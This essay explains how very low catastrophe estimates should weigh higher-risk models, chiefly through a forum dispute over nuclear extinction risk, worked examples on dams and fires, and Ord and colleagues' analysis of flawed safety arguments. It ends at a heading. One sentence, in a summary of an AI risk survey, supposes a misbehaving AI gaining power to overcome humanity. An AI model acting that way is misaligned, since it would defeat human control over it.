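# Very low risk estimates and the weight owed to models that predict higher risk

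## What is the dispute about?

Researchers who study global catastrophes try to estimate the probability of events that have never happened, such as human extinction through nuclear war. With no past cases to count, they reason from assumptions about weapons, smoke, harvests and the history of war, and different assumptions lead to very different estimates. The dispute is about how much researchers who arrive at a very low estimate should raise it simply because other models predict a higher risk.

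A 2024 exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, shows the dispute clearly. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a conference talk from February 2024, Toby Ord reviewed the risks he had described in his book *The Precipice* (2020). The book gives his best guesses for several existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of some other permanent loss of humanity's potential. His guess for the existential risk from nuclear war over the next hundred years was 1 in 1,000. Ord stressed that he had rounded these figures, usually to the nearest factor of ten. He offered no new ones in the talk, though he thought nuclear risk had gone up since the book.

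Ord put *The Precipice Revisited* online in July 2024, and Vasco Grilo commented under the forum's copy. Grilo wrote that he used to defer to Ord a lot but no longer did. He had published his own estimate of the risk of human extinction from nuclear war that February, which was 5.93 × 10⁻¹² a year, or about 1 in 169 billion. He derived a figure of 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year (1 in 200,000) from Ord's book, which is 843,000 times as high. For volcanoes, the two estimates differed by a factor of 14.8 million.

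Grilo reached 5 × 10⁻⁶ per year by halving Ord's 1 in 1,000 and spreading the result over a century. Grilo halved it because Ord had said he took direct extinction and the collapse of civilisation to contribute about equally to the existential risk from nuclear war. Without the halving, the ratio would be about 1.7 million. Grilo also doubted that extinction of this kind would usually be existential in Ord's sense, because another intelligent species would have a billion years to evolve. These points do not come close to closing the gap between the two estimates.

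Stephen Clare, a researcher at the Center for International Governance Innovation, asked how Grilo's estimate accounted for model uncertainty, the possibility that the model behind an estimate is wrong. He did not understand how anyone could grant that a nuclear war might cause extinction and still arrive at roughly 1 in 160 billion (his rounding). He wrote that this figure implied extreme confidence, and that putting almost any weight on models with higher probabilities would lead to a much higher estimate.

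Clare and Grilo had disagreed before about war in general. Clare had put the chance of an extinction-level war this century at about 1%. In an earlier post, *Can a war cause human extinction*, Grilo converted that to 0.0124% a year and compared it with his own annual estimate from records of war deaths, 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is lower by a factor of about two billion.

### One dam, two models

The argument uses a handful of terms from probability theory, and a small invented case is enough to explain them.

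A *credence* is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.01 that it will rain tomorrow should pay up to one cent for a ticket that pays a dollar if it does. A *model* is a set of assumptions that yields a probability for an event. Suppose a town lies below an old dam, and an engineer has two models of the dam. If the dam is sound, it has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of failing in any year. If it has a hidden crack, the chance is 1 in 100. The two predictions differ by four *orders of magnitude*, or factors of ten.

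The *weight* of a model is the credence that it is the right one, and the weights of rival models sum to 1. Say the engineer gives the sound-dam model 99% and the cracked-dam model 1%. The *overall probability* of failure is each model's probability multiplied by its weight, added up:

(0.99 × 0.000001) + (0.01 × 0.01) ≈ 0.000101

That is about 1 in 9,900 a year, or about a hundred times what the sound-dam model predicts, even though the engineer is nearly sure that the dam is sound. The cracked-dam model has only 1% of the weight but accounts for 99% of the total probability.

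Now suppose the engineer chose those weights before looking in the town archive. The weights are then *priors*, which are credences held before some piece of evidence comes in. The archive shows that the dam has stood for 200 years. A model's *likelihood* is the probability of that evidence if the model is true. A sound dam would survive 200 years with probability 0.9998. A dam with a 1 in 100 chance of failing each year would survive that long with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.134.

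The engineer uses Bayes' rule to get the new weights, multiplying each prior by its likelihood and rescaling the results to sum to 1. The product is 0.01 × 0.134 = 0.00134 for the cracked-dam model and 0.99 × 0.9998 = 0.98980 for the sound-dam model. Dividing the first product by the sum of the two gives the cracked-dam model a new weight of 0.00135, or about 0.14%.

| | Weight of sound-dam model | Weight of cracked-dam model | Overall probability of failure per year |
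|---|---|---|---|
| Before the archive | 99% | 1% | about 1 in 9,900 |
| After the archive | 99.86% | 0.14% | about 1 in 69,000 |

Clare and Grilo could each cite part of this table in support of their position. The cracked-dam model lost most of its weight because of what it predicted, which reduced the overall probability by a factor of seven. That probability is still more than fourteen times the sound-dam figure.

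People also use the term *best guess*, the single figure that an estimator reports, for different things. The engineer might report 1 in 1,000,000, meaning the prediction of the model most likely to be right. A colleague who took this for the overall probability would buy far too little flood insurance. Grilo's 5.93 × 10⁻¹² is the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of two estimates, one drawn from past wars and the other from a chain of probabilities specific to nuclear war. Ord's 1 in 1,000 is a rounded personal judgement.

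### The case for raising the estimate

Clare's objection requires only that a higher-risk model (one whose probability lies far above the estimator's best guess) get some weight, even if it is unlikely to be correct. For example, if a model predicts the 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year that Grilo derived from Ord's book and gets a weight of 1 in 1,000, it contributes 5 × 10⁻⁹ to the overall probability, about 840 times Grilo's entire estimate. So Grilo has to be almost certain that every model with a much higher prediction is wrong, rather than merely think his own is probably right. He has to be that certain even though there are no cases to learn from, since no two nuclear-armed states have ever fought an all-out nuclear war.

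A remark in Ord's talk helps to explain why someone might settle on a much higher figure. Ord said that, with present arsenals, there is no known scientific pathway from an all-out war to human extinction, and no solid story about how such a war could permanently end civilisation. He gave this as one reason why he had not rated the risk higher, but he had still put it at 1 in 1,000 over the century. Much of that figure presumably reflects things that nobody has modelled yet, including the larger arsenals he now expected.

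Linch Zhang, another forum member, made a related objection, that Grilo allowed too little for the chance that the statistical model itself was wrong. Zhang could see a case for a prior below one in a million a year, perhaps even as low as one in a billion, but asked how historical data alone could justify going substantially below that. He still wanted to use the data, and he agreed that very agnostic starting points would be foolish as a general policy.

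### Grilo's two answers

Grilo's first reply was that a person can, at least in theory, be quite uncertain and still have a low best guess, because there are infinitely many orders of magnitude between zero and any tiny number. Suppose somebody thinks the yearly probability of a certain catastrophe lies anywhere between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹¹. That range spans nine orders of magnitude, yet no average of the numbers in it can exceed 10⁻¹¹. Whether uncertainty is a reason to raise an estimate therefore depends on how much of it, if any, extends to high values.

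He qualified the point by noting that more uncertainty tends to raise the mean of a heavy-tailed distribution even if the median (the value with half the probability on each side) stays the same. In such a distribution, a few rare values are vastly larger than the typical ones. Grilo accepted this but was unsure how far it applied to his case. He had used heavy-tailed distributions wherever he thought them appropriate, for instance for the amount of soot that nuclear explosions would send into the stratosphere. He had also tried to allow for model uncertainty by assuming a one-in-a-million chance of extinction if a war left the world with too little food.

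Grilo took the uncertainty seriously. In *Can a war cause human extinction* he wrote that his extinction estimates "can all easily be wrong by many OOMs" (orders of magnitude). He evidently thought this was consistent with giving a best guess that had eleven zeros after the decimal point.

As a side note, Grilo mentioned the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with an outstanding record at prediction) estimated the chances of various catastrophes. Of 161 forecasters, 10 put the risk of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at exactly zero. He guessed that these 10 knew the risk was above zero but considered it astronomically low, as he did. The other 151 gave higher figures, so the results show at most that some forecasters agreed with him.

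Grilo's other answer concerns how models are weighted. He wrote that arguments like Clare's used to persuade him, and that people who work on global catastrophic risk make them in many contexts. He had come to think that they often overlook that "the weight a model should receive is not independent of its predictions." Clare's argument seems to assign each model a modest weight before considering what it predicts. But a forecaster who discovers that one of five weather models predicts snow in Cairo for every day of July would cut that model's weight below a fifth without first finding the bug in the code.

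In the case of war, the argument is that a high extinction risk conflicts with the low prior Grilo drew from historical conflicts, meaning the probability based on past wars before anyone adds what is special about a nuclear one. In the deadliest year of the data he used, which run from 1816 to 2014, war killed combatants equal to 0.150% of the world's population. Proponents of a model on which wars have a real chance of killing everybody have to explain why the record looks so mild. If they can't, the model should get less weight, and perhaps so little that its high prediction no longer raises the overall risk estimate.

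Grilo acknowledged that past wars are an imperfect guide to nuclear war. He allowed that weapons technology might justify a much higher figure than the war record suggests, but thought that raising it by so many orders of magnitude would require extraordinary evidence. Clare suggested that nuclear weapons might be that kind of evidence, and Grilo "somewhat" agreed. Both accept that evidence should change the weight given to models that predict higher risk, but they disagree about how far a record of mostly non-nuclear wars can reduce it.

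Grilo also asked, in effect, which higher-risk models Clare had in mind, saying that he knew of no detailed quantitative model, based on empirical data, that estimates the probability of extinction from nuclear war. A defender of Clare can reply that an expert's rough judgement counts as a model in the relevant sense, as does the bare hypothesis that a war would do damage through some route that Grilo's calculation leaves out.

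Grilo meant his point about weights to apply beyond war. In a later discussion with the philosopher Richard Chappell, he applied it to "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger promises an astronomical reward in return for a small payment and relies on the victim's reluctance to call the promise impossible. Grilo thought the victim's mistake was to estimate the probability that the stranger would keep the promise without considering the size of the reward.

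### Why the number matters

The difference between two tiny probabilities matters a great deal to anyone deciding how to spend a budget. For example, a programme might cut the yearly risk of extinction from nuclear war by one hundredth. With a world population of 8 billion and the figure that Grilo derived from Ord, the programme would save 400 lives a year in expectation (averaged over all possible outcomes) through its effect on extinction alone. With Grilo's own figure, it would save about one life every 2,100 years. Counting future generations does not help settle the matter, because it multiplies both results by the same factor.

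According to Ord, the MacArthur Foundation supplied about 45% of all funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction before it pulled out, and experts had to leave the field. Whether a donor that aims to prevent extinction should fill the gap depends heavily on which of the two numbers is closer to the truth. Grilo concluded that such donors would do better to fund work on artificial intelligence, where he put the extinction risk at 0.001% a year, more than a million times his nuclear figure. He still thought nuclear work could deserve money, but wanted people to judge it by ordinary cost-benefit analysis, as they might judge a malaria programme. The case for it would then rest mainly on the many people who could die in a nuclear war that humanity survives.

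## Can a very low estimate sit beside higher-risk models?

Simple algebra shows that a low estimate leaves very little weight for the higher-risk models that Clare raised in the comments under *The Precipice Revisited* if the estimate is an overall probability, but plenty if it is a median.

### The ceiling on weight

Call the overall probability *p*. Choose any threshold *q*, and let *W* be the total weight of all the models that predict *q* or more. Each of those models predicts at least *q*, so together they contribute at least *W* × *q* to the overall probability. The other models may add to that, but they can't subtract from it, because no model predicts a negative probability. It follows that

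*p* ≥ *W* × *q*, and so *W* ≤ *p* / *q*

This is a case of Markov's inequality, a basic result in probability theory. It holds for any number of models and any choice of weights.

After visiting the archive, the engineer with the old dam put its overall probability of failure at about 1 in 69,000 a year, or 0.0000145. Models that predict 1 in 100 or more can then have at most 0.145% of the weight, and the cracked-dam model's 0.135% is within that limit. She could not consistently report 1 in 69,000 and also believe that there was a 5% chance of a crack.

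Grilo's estimate of *p* is 5.93 × 10⁻¹² a year. If the threshold is the 5 × 10⁻⁶ he derived from Ord's book, all the models that predict at least that much risk can have a combined weight of at most about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, or 1 in 843,000. These models include expert judgements and the hypothesis that a war would kill people through some route nobody has thought of.

The table gives the ceiling for several thresholds. Three of the thresholds are median forecasts by different groups in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The forecasts covered the period to 2050, and Grilo converted them to yearly figures.

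| Threshold: yearly risk of extinction from nuclear war | Where the figure comes from | Most weight that models at or above it can have |
|---|---|---|
| 5.53 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Grilo's own model of nuclear war | 1 in 93 |
| 3.57 × 10⁻⁶ | superforecasters | 1 in 602,000 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Ord's book, as Grilo converted it | 1 in 843,000 |
| 4.29 × 10⁻⁵ | experts on the subject | 1 in 7.2 million |
| 6.08 × 10⁻⁵ | experts on existential risk in general | 1 in 10.3 million |

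Someone can take higher-risk models into account and still reach a very low estimate, provided they are nearly certain that those models are wrong. Grilo has to be almost as sure that Ord's figure is too high as that twenty tosses of a fair coin won't all land heads, which happens about once in a million attempts. People are rightly that sure of many things, but whether anyone can be that sure about nuclear war depends on the evidence. How steeply a model's weight should fall as its predicted risk rises also depends on the evidence.

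Thomas Kwa, another forum member, used the same inequality in the other direction when he commented on Grilo's estimate. He argued that a figure meant to guide donations should average over the estimator's uncertainty. Even if there is a 90% chance that some risk is practically zero, a 10% chance that it exceeds 0.001% makes the overall probability at least a tenth of 0.001%, or 0.0001%.

Grilo agreed and said he expected his own estimate to stay astronomically low, so he has to reject the 10%. If the 0.001% is a yearly risk, his estimate allows a weight of at most 1 in 1.7 million on models that predict a risk that high.

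He also countered that for the superforecasters' figure to be correct, his model would have to miss 99.9998% of the total risk, which he would find really surprising. But a model can miss nearly all of the risk and still be very likely to be right. Before the engineer visited the archive, she was 99% sure of the sound-dam model, which accounted for only 1% of her overall probability. Similarly, someone could be 96% sure of Grilo's result and give the other 4% to a model with a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000. Their overall probability would be 4 × 10⁻⁶, slightly more than the superforecasters' figure. Kwa made a similar point, that when the modelled risk is extremely low, it is no surprise if almost all of the actual risk comes from outside the model.

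### If the best guess is a median

The ceiling applies to overall probabilities, which are means. A median can be much lower, because only half the weight has to lie at or below it. For example, a forecaster might give 51% to a model with a risk of 10⁻¹¹ and 49% to a model with a risk of 1 in 100. Her median is 10⁻¹¹, so she can truthfully say that she is very uncertain and that her best guess is tiny, but her overall probability is about 1 in 200.

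The difference matters when she has to act. A ticket that pays a million dollars if the event happens is worth $4,900 to her, but she would sell it for a thousandth of a cent if she priced it by her median.

Her two models are an extreme case, but smoother distributions behave similarly. Grilo mentioned the *lognormal* distribution, which is a bell curve on a scale of orders of magnitude. A value ten times the median is as likely as a value one tenth of the median. The two don't cancel out in the mean, because the high value exceeds the median by nine times the median, while the low value falls short of it by only nine tenths. The wider the curve, the further the mean is above the median.

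The exact relation is

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

where σ, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm, measures the width of the curve. To find σ, take the ratio between the 95th and the 5th percentile (the values with 5% of the probability above and below them respectively) and divide its natural logarithm by 3.29. For a median of 10⁻¹¹, the results are as follows.

| Ratio of 95th to 5th percentile | 5th percentile | 95th percentile | Mean |
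|---|---|---|---|
| 10² | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 10⁴ | 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 7 × 10⁻⁸ |

In the first row, it makes little difference whether the best guess is a mean or a median. In the last row, the mean is almost 7,000 times the median and lies above the 95th percentile. Someone with those beliefs is 95% sure that the risk is below 10⁻⁸, but should bet as if it were 7 × 10⁻⁸.

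Grilo had told Clare he was unsure how far this effect applied to his own estimate. The table suggests it could matter a lot, depending on how many orders of magnitude he thinks the risk might span.

He points out that someone can be very uncertain and still have a low best guess. This is also true when the best guess is a mean, if most of the uncertainty is about how far below the estimate the true figure lies. If 5.93 × 10⁻¹² were the mean of a lognormal distribution as wide as the one in the last row, the median would be about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶. Someone who believed this would be uncertain across many orders of magnitude, and would also think the risk was probably thousands of times lower than the figure they reported.

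### What Grilo's figure is

Grilo reported the geometric mean of two estimates, 5.53 × 10⁻¹⁰ from his model of nuclear war and 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴ from the record of deaths in past wars.

For the first estimate, he multiplied three probabilities. One was a 1.31% yearly chance that somebody detonates a nuclear weapon in war, based on the 29% chance of this happening before 2050 given by users of the forecasting website Metaculus. The yearly figure is close to the historical rate of one year with wartime detonations (1945) out of 79.

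Next, he estimated a 4.22% chance that a nuclear war would leave the world unable to produce enough calories. He ran a simulation a million times, varying the number of detonations, the share aimed at targets such as cities, and the soot that would reach the stratosphere and block sunlight. He counted a run as a food production failure if the soot exceeded 84.2 million tonnes. In using this threshold, he assumed that people would share food equally, waste none of it at home and eat all the edible animal feed. He thought the adaptations people actually made would help about as much.

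The last factor is the chance that humanity dies out if food production falls short. Grilo set it at one in a million, because a typical mammal species lasts about a million years. A commenter objected that this is the rate at which species die out in general, while the calculation should use the rate for a species that has just run short of food. The commenter added that, by the same reasoning, nuclear war would pose no extra risk, since the chance of extinction would be one in a million with or without it. Grilo replied that well-fed humans are much safer than a typical mammal and would face a comparable risk only once food ran short.

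That reply explains why one in a million might be reasonable, but it is still a rough guess, and the result is very sensitive to it. If someone is 99% sure that Grilo's number is right, but gives a 1% chance that the probability of extinction after such a food shortage is 1 in 100, the average for this step rises to about 1 in 10,000. The result of the whole model then rises a hundredfold, to about 5.6 × 10⁻⁸. Grilo said his estimate would have been orders of magnitude lower if the one in a million had not included an allowance for unknown dangers. He also cited Luke Oman, a co-author of a 2007 study of nuclear winter, who guessed that the risk of extinction was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 for a war that sent up 150 million tonnes of soot. Grilo thought this was compatible with his own figure because his threshold was little more than half as much soot.

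The second estimate, 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴, summarises many curves that Grilo fitted to the war record. How to pool those curves is a separate dispute, but the overall probability also depends on how their summary is combined with the nuclear model's estimate. Giving each estimate half the weight yields their arithmetic mean, 2.77 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is about 47 times the figure Grilo reported.

These two estimates give an overall probability of 5.93 × 10⁻¹² only if the nuclear model gets 1.06% of the weight and the war record gets 98.94%. Grilo could defend those weights, but he would have to argue for them. A plain geometric mean gives the two estimates equal weight, so using one doesn't suggest that he thought his own model of nuclear war was almost certainly wrong.

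A better defence of the geometric mean is that the two numbers might be noisy estimates of a single quantity, each as likely to be too high by some factor as too low by the same factor. Averaging on a logarithmic scale then makes sense, and the geometric mean estimates the middle of the range. But that middle is a kind of median, and the overall probability would be higher than that.

Grilo made that adjustment elsewhere in the same calculation. He had two estimates of the soot per kiloton of explosive yield, one about 68 times the other. The mean of the lognormal distribution he fitted to them was about nine times their geometric mean and slightly above the higher estimate. He noted that this happens because the mean of a lognormal distribution grows with its uncertainty.

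Doing the same with his two extinction estimates would give a mean of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, some 300 times the higher estimate. That mean is not credible, because about an eighth of it comes from values above 1, which are impossible for a probability, and we can infer very little about the tail of a distribution from two points. Still, the example shows that a donor can learn little about the overall probability from the geometric mean alone.

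None of this brings Grilo's estimate close to Ord's. Even the arithmetic mean of 2.77 × 10⁻¹⁰ is 18,000 times lower than the figure from Ord's book. Using it would raise the maximum weight on models that predict at least as much risk as Ord from 1 in 843,000 to 1 in 18,000, which is easier to defend but still requires great confidence that those models are wrong.

### A similar argument about AI

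The same question about means arose in 2022 over much larger probabilities. The Future Fund, a charitable funder, had announced an essay contest for work that might change its views on the future of AI. Its central estimate was a 15% chance of catastrophe if somebody invented artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most of what people can do. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Alex Bates (2022) put the risk from an AGI that escapes human control at about 1.6%.

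Bates surveyed 42 people with an interest in the subject, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The questions followed a model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith in which catastrophe requires six things to happen in sequence. For example, people must have strong incentives to build AGI, safe systems must be harder to build than unsafe ones, and a misbehaving system must gain enough power to overcome humanity. Respondents gave a probability for each step, assuming the earlier ones had happened. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% probability of catastrophe.

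Bates then used a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had developed to study why humans see no sign of alien civilisations. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%.

Results this low are common because one low answer sharply reduces a product, and further answers cannot raise it again. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%. A sixth answer could be at most 100%, which would leave the total at 1.3%.

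Bates wrote that "means are misleading" when uncertainty about such probabilities spans several orders of magnitude, and preferred to present the whole distribution. But the headline 1.6% was also an average, the geometric mean of the odds in the 5,000 results. The arithmetic mean of the results was 9.65%, about six times as high.

A commenter pointed out a problem with using 1.6% as the probability of catastrophe. The risk was above 35% in 7.6% of the simulated cases, so the overall probability implied by Bates's own distribution must be at least 7.6% of 35%, or 2.66%. Kwa later used the same argument against Grilo.

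Another commenter described a bet to show why this matters for a one-off decision. You toss a fair coin and a second coin whose chance of landing heads is either 2% or 98%, with both equally likely. You win $80 if both coins land heads and lose $20 otherwise. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, so it is 25% overall, and the bet is worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives a chance of only about 9%, so anyone who relied on it would turn the bet down.

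The work on aliens doesn't support a different conclusion. Bates borrowed an illustration from the writer Scott Alexander, in which God tosses a coin and creates 10 billion alien civilisations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The mean number of civilisations is 5 billion, yet nobody should be surprised to see no aliens, because the probability that there are none is 50%. The mean is misleading here because it averages numbers of civilisations rather than probabilities. Someone unsure whether the coin was fair would find the probability of no civilisations by taking the arithmetic mean of its probabilities under each possible bias.

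Bates replied that there was a plausible case for either average and that the distribution was the point of the essay. Jaime Sevilla, who generally favours the geometric mean of odds for combining forecasts, had suggested using it for the considered opinions of several experts and using the arithmetic mean for models whose assumptions exclude each other. The engineer's two models of the dam have such assumptions, so the arithmetic mean applies under Sevilla's rule.

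The random mixing of answers also lowered Bates's result. It treats each step as independent, so it often combines a pessimist's answer to one question with an optimist's answer to another. But respondents tend to be consistently optimistic or pessimistic. When Bates multiplied each person's own six answers instead, the arithmetic mean rose from about 9.6% to 17.3%, slightly above the Future Fund's 15%.

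In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) discusses models that treat AI catastrophe as the failure of several layers of protection. He argues that someone with no reason to favour one possibility over another should give catastrophe a higher probability than might first seem right, because of how the layers relate to each other. For example, two layers that each have an even chance of failing will both fail a quarter of the time if they are independent, but half of the time if they always fail together.

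Bates's survey records what some people thought in 2022. In 2026, expert estimates of the risk from AI still range from well below 1% to above 50%.

Bates did have a good reason to look beyond the mean, and illustrated it with the example of a house. The owner believes it has a 10% chance of catching fire each year. She then learns that an electrician called Smith wired some houses in the area so badly that they have a 50% chance, while the others have a 1% chance. Her 10% estimate is right only if there is about an 18% chance that Smith wired her house. It is now well worth finding out who did the wiring, because she would sell the house if it was Smith and could relax if it was someone else.

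The distribution also changes the forecast for a longer stay. With a steady 10% a year, she would have a 41% chance of at least one fire in five years. Given the uncertainty about Smith, the chance is only 22%, because most of the risk falls on a few houses that would burn repeatedly. But if she has to insure the house today for one year and can't find out who wired it, the fair price depends only on the 10%.

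## What if the argument for the low number is wrong?

An estimator can weigh rival models carefully and still make a mistake that invalidates all of them, such as an arithmetic error or a false assumption that they share. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows how this possibility affects very low estimates. Ord published his own figures twelve years later in *The Precipice*.

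They pointed out that a scientific report on a possible catastrophe gives its probability on the assumption that the report's argument is sound. The report can't fully allow for the chance that its own argument is unsound, because that would take a further argument, which might have flaws too. If X stands for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

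The upright bar means "given that". The engineer used the same sum for her dam, but her second model, the cracked dam, gave a definite prediction. Here the second product assumes only that something is wrong with the argument, so it is much harder to know what probability to put in.

In the paper's example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at 10⁻⁹. The report's argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. Together these add a risk of one in a million, which makes the total about a thousand times the report's figure. Adding the same amount to a 10% risk would raise it only to about 10.0001%.

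Grilo wrote that unknown factors might just as well mean that he had overestimated the risk of extinction from nuclear war, so they shouldn't move his best guess either way. Ord and colleagues had already considered this objection and accepted it for estimates in general, but they argued that when an estimate is close to zero, almost any other value is higher. If Grilo's estimate of 5.93 × 10⁻¹² a year is too high, correcting it can lower it by at most that amount. If it is too low, the correction could be millions of times larger. Corrections in the two directions cancel out on average only if the large upward ones are correspondingly rare.

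### How arguments fail

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into theory, model and calculation. When astronomers work out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, Newton's mechanics can serve as the theory. The model applies it to the case at hand, with the positions and masses of whichever bodies the astronomers decide to include. The calculation then works out what the model predicts. The argument is sound if the theory (T) and the model (M) are adequate, meaning accurate enough for the purpose, and the calculation (C) is correct:

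P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

The paper gives historical examples of all three kinds of failure. Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years from its rate of heat loss. Nobody then knew about radioactivity, which supplies additional heat, so his theory was inadequate. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the relevant physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In 1999, NASA lost a Mars probe because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

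Castle Bravo is the most worrying of these for anyone who relies on a risk estimate, because the designers were experts in a hard science and knew how high the stakes were.

Ord and colleagues used journal retraction rates to estimate how often arguments fail. The raw rate in a large biomedical database was about 6 in 100,000. Using a statistical model, they estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treated retractions as a lower bound on serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted.

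"Probing the Improbable" uses hospital records because it had no reliable statistics on calculation errors in risk assessment. Hospital staff got about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though such mistakes can kill. Risk analysts are probably more careful but unlikely to be many orders of magnitude better, according to the paper, which suggests an error rate of 1 in 1,000 per simple calculation. It also cites a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors.

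This evidence, all from 2008 or earlier, makes it hard to claim that the chance of a flaw in a complicated argument is much below 1 in 1,000. But a flaw need not change the conclusion. Most of the errors in the two journals came from rounding or copying. If "flawed" covers errors like these, P(not A) goes up, but P(X | not A) goes down, because the conclusion will usually still hold. Retraction rates and dosing errors are therefore some evidence about P(not A), but almost no evidence about P(X | not A).

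### The collider safety case

Ord and colleagues tested their approach on two particle colliders, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. Some people feared that collisions could create a black hole that would consume the Earth, or "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. The main argument that the colliders were safe was that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years, many at much higher energies, and the Moon and stars have survived.

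In 1999, Dar, De Rújula and colleagues used this reasoning to put the risk from strange matter at RHIC below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the argument. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, over a million times the figure the argument was meant to support.

Critics found mistakes in the RHIC safety work. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), which discusses how courts should handle such risks, a second team led by Busza derived a limit of 1 in 5,000 under one set of assumptions and said it left "a comfortable margin of error". The team revised its paper after the physicist Adrian Kent pointed out problems with the analysis.

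In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a deeper flaw. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so they would see that the Earth had survived even if such disasters were common. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this effect and concluded that the risk was below 10⁻¹² a year.

RHIC's history supports a fairly high P(not A), but it gives little support to a high P(X | not A). When Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument, they got a tighter upper limit on the risk than Dar's team had, and found no sign of danger. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2004) explains why a flaw in this kind of argument need not point to danger. The RHIC analyses gave upper limits on the risk and were consistent with a true risk of zero. A mistake in deriving such a limit removes some reassurance without making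 a disaster any more plausible. Kent still thought that anyone relying on the limit alone should ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were exactly that high.

The LHC's safety case rested on three lines of argument about black holes, set out by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano in 2008:

- Several physical theories predict that any black holes would evaporate almost at once.
- If they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have shown charged black holes to be harmless.
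- If they were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

Ord and colleagues praised this structure because each argument covers some of the cases where the previous one fails. Giddings and Mangano published no probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. An error in the physics is far more likely than that, so the figure can't serve as an overall probability.

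Ord and colleagues then asked how small the second product would have to be for the experiment to be acceptable. Destroying the Earth would kill at least the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of disaster must not exceed 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if only one argument in 10,000 of this quality had a serious flaw, P(X | not A) would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without a substantial argument, though they admitted that "we really have very little idea" what the probability is. They wanted further analysis by people from several disciplines.

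A physicist could try to supply the missing argument. For the Earth to be in danger, the collider would have to produce black holes, and they would have to be stable and grow fast. Suppose the safety case is flawed. If each of these three conditions then has an independent 1 in 10 chance of holding, the probability of disaster is 1 in 1,000, just within the limit. If each has an even chance, the probability is 1 in 8, about 80 times too high. Nobody has data to show which guess is better.

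### The probability given failure

The same difficulty arises with any very low estimate. For example, an argument might give a catastrophe a probability of 10⁻¹² but have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound.

| Probability of catastrophe if the argument is unsound | Contribution from that case | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁷ | about 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹² | about 2 × 10⁻¹² |

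Allowing for a mistake multiplies the estimate by 100,000 in the first row but only doubles it in the second. Both rows assume the same chance of a mistake, so we can't use evidence that scientists often make mistakes to decide which row is right.

People often choose the probability given failure by feel, because they don't know what has gone wrong. A defender of the practice can cite *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which discusses the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger*. It argues that risk managers often have to use imprecise, contested probabilities drawn from experts' qualitative judgements, because they can't avoid making a choice. That justifies using a rough number, but the decision may then depend on which one somebody picks.

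Ord and colleagues also considered the objection that their argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They replied that there is no plausible mechanism by which it would, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous. The possibility that a safety argument is wrong therefore counts against an action only if there is some reason to think that the action would then make catastrophe more likely.

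Suppose Grilo is right that there is a 1.31% chance each year that somebody detonates a nuclear weapon in war, but the rest of his argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being badly wrong. For the extinction risk to reach the superforecasters' 3.57 × 10⁻⁶ a year, about 27% of such wars would have to cause extinction if the argument is wrong, which few people would believe. If the chance of a bad mistake is 1 in 10, the required share falls to 1 in 370.

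A 1 in 10 chance that Grilo's argument is wrong seems more plausible than 1 in 1,000, because the last step of his calculation is a guess and he agreed that people should be sceptical of any model that puts a risk so low. Even then, he can question whether a share of 1 in 370 is realistic, since nobody has described a route from present arsenals to extinction. If the share were 1 in 100,000, the overall probability would be about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ a year, which is some 2,200 times Grilo's estimate but 1/270 of the superforecasters'.

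### Mortgages and random digits

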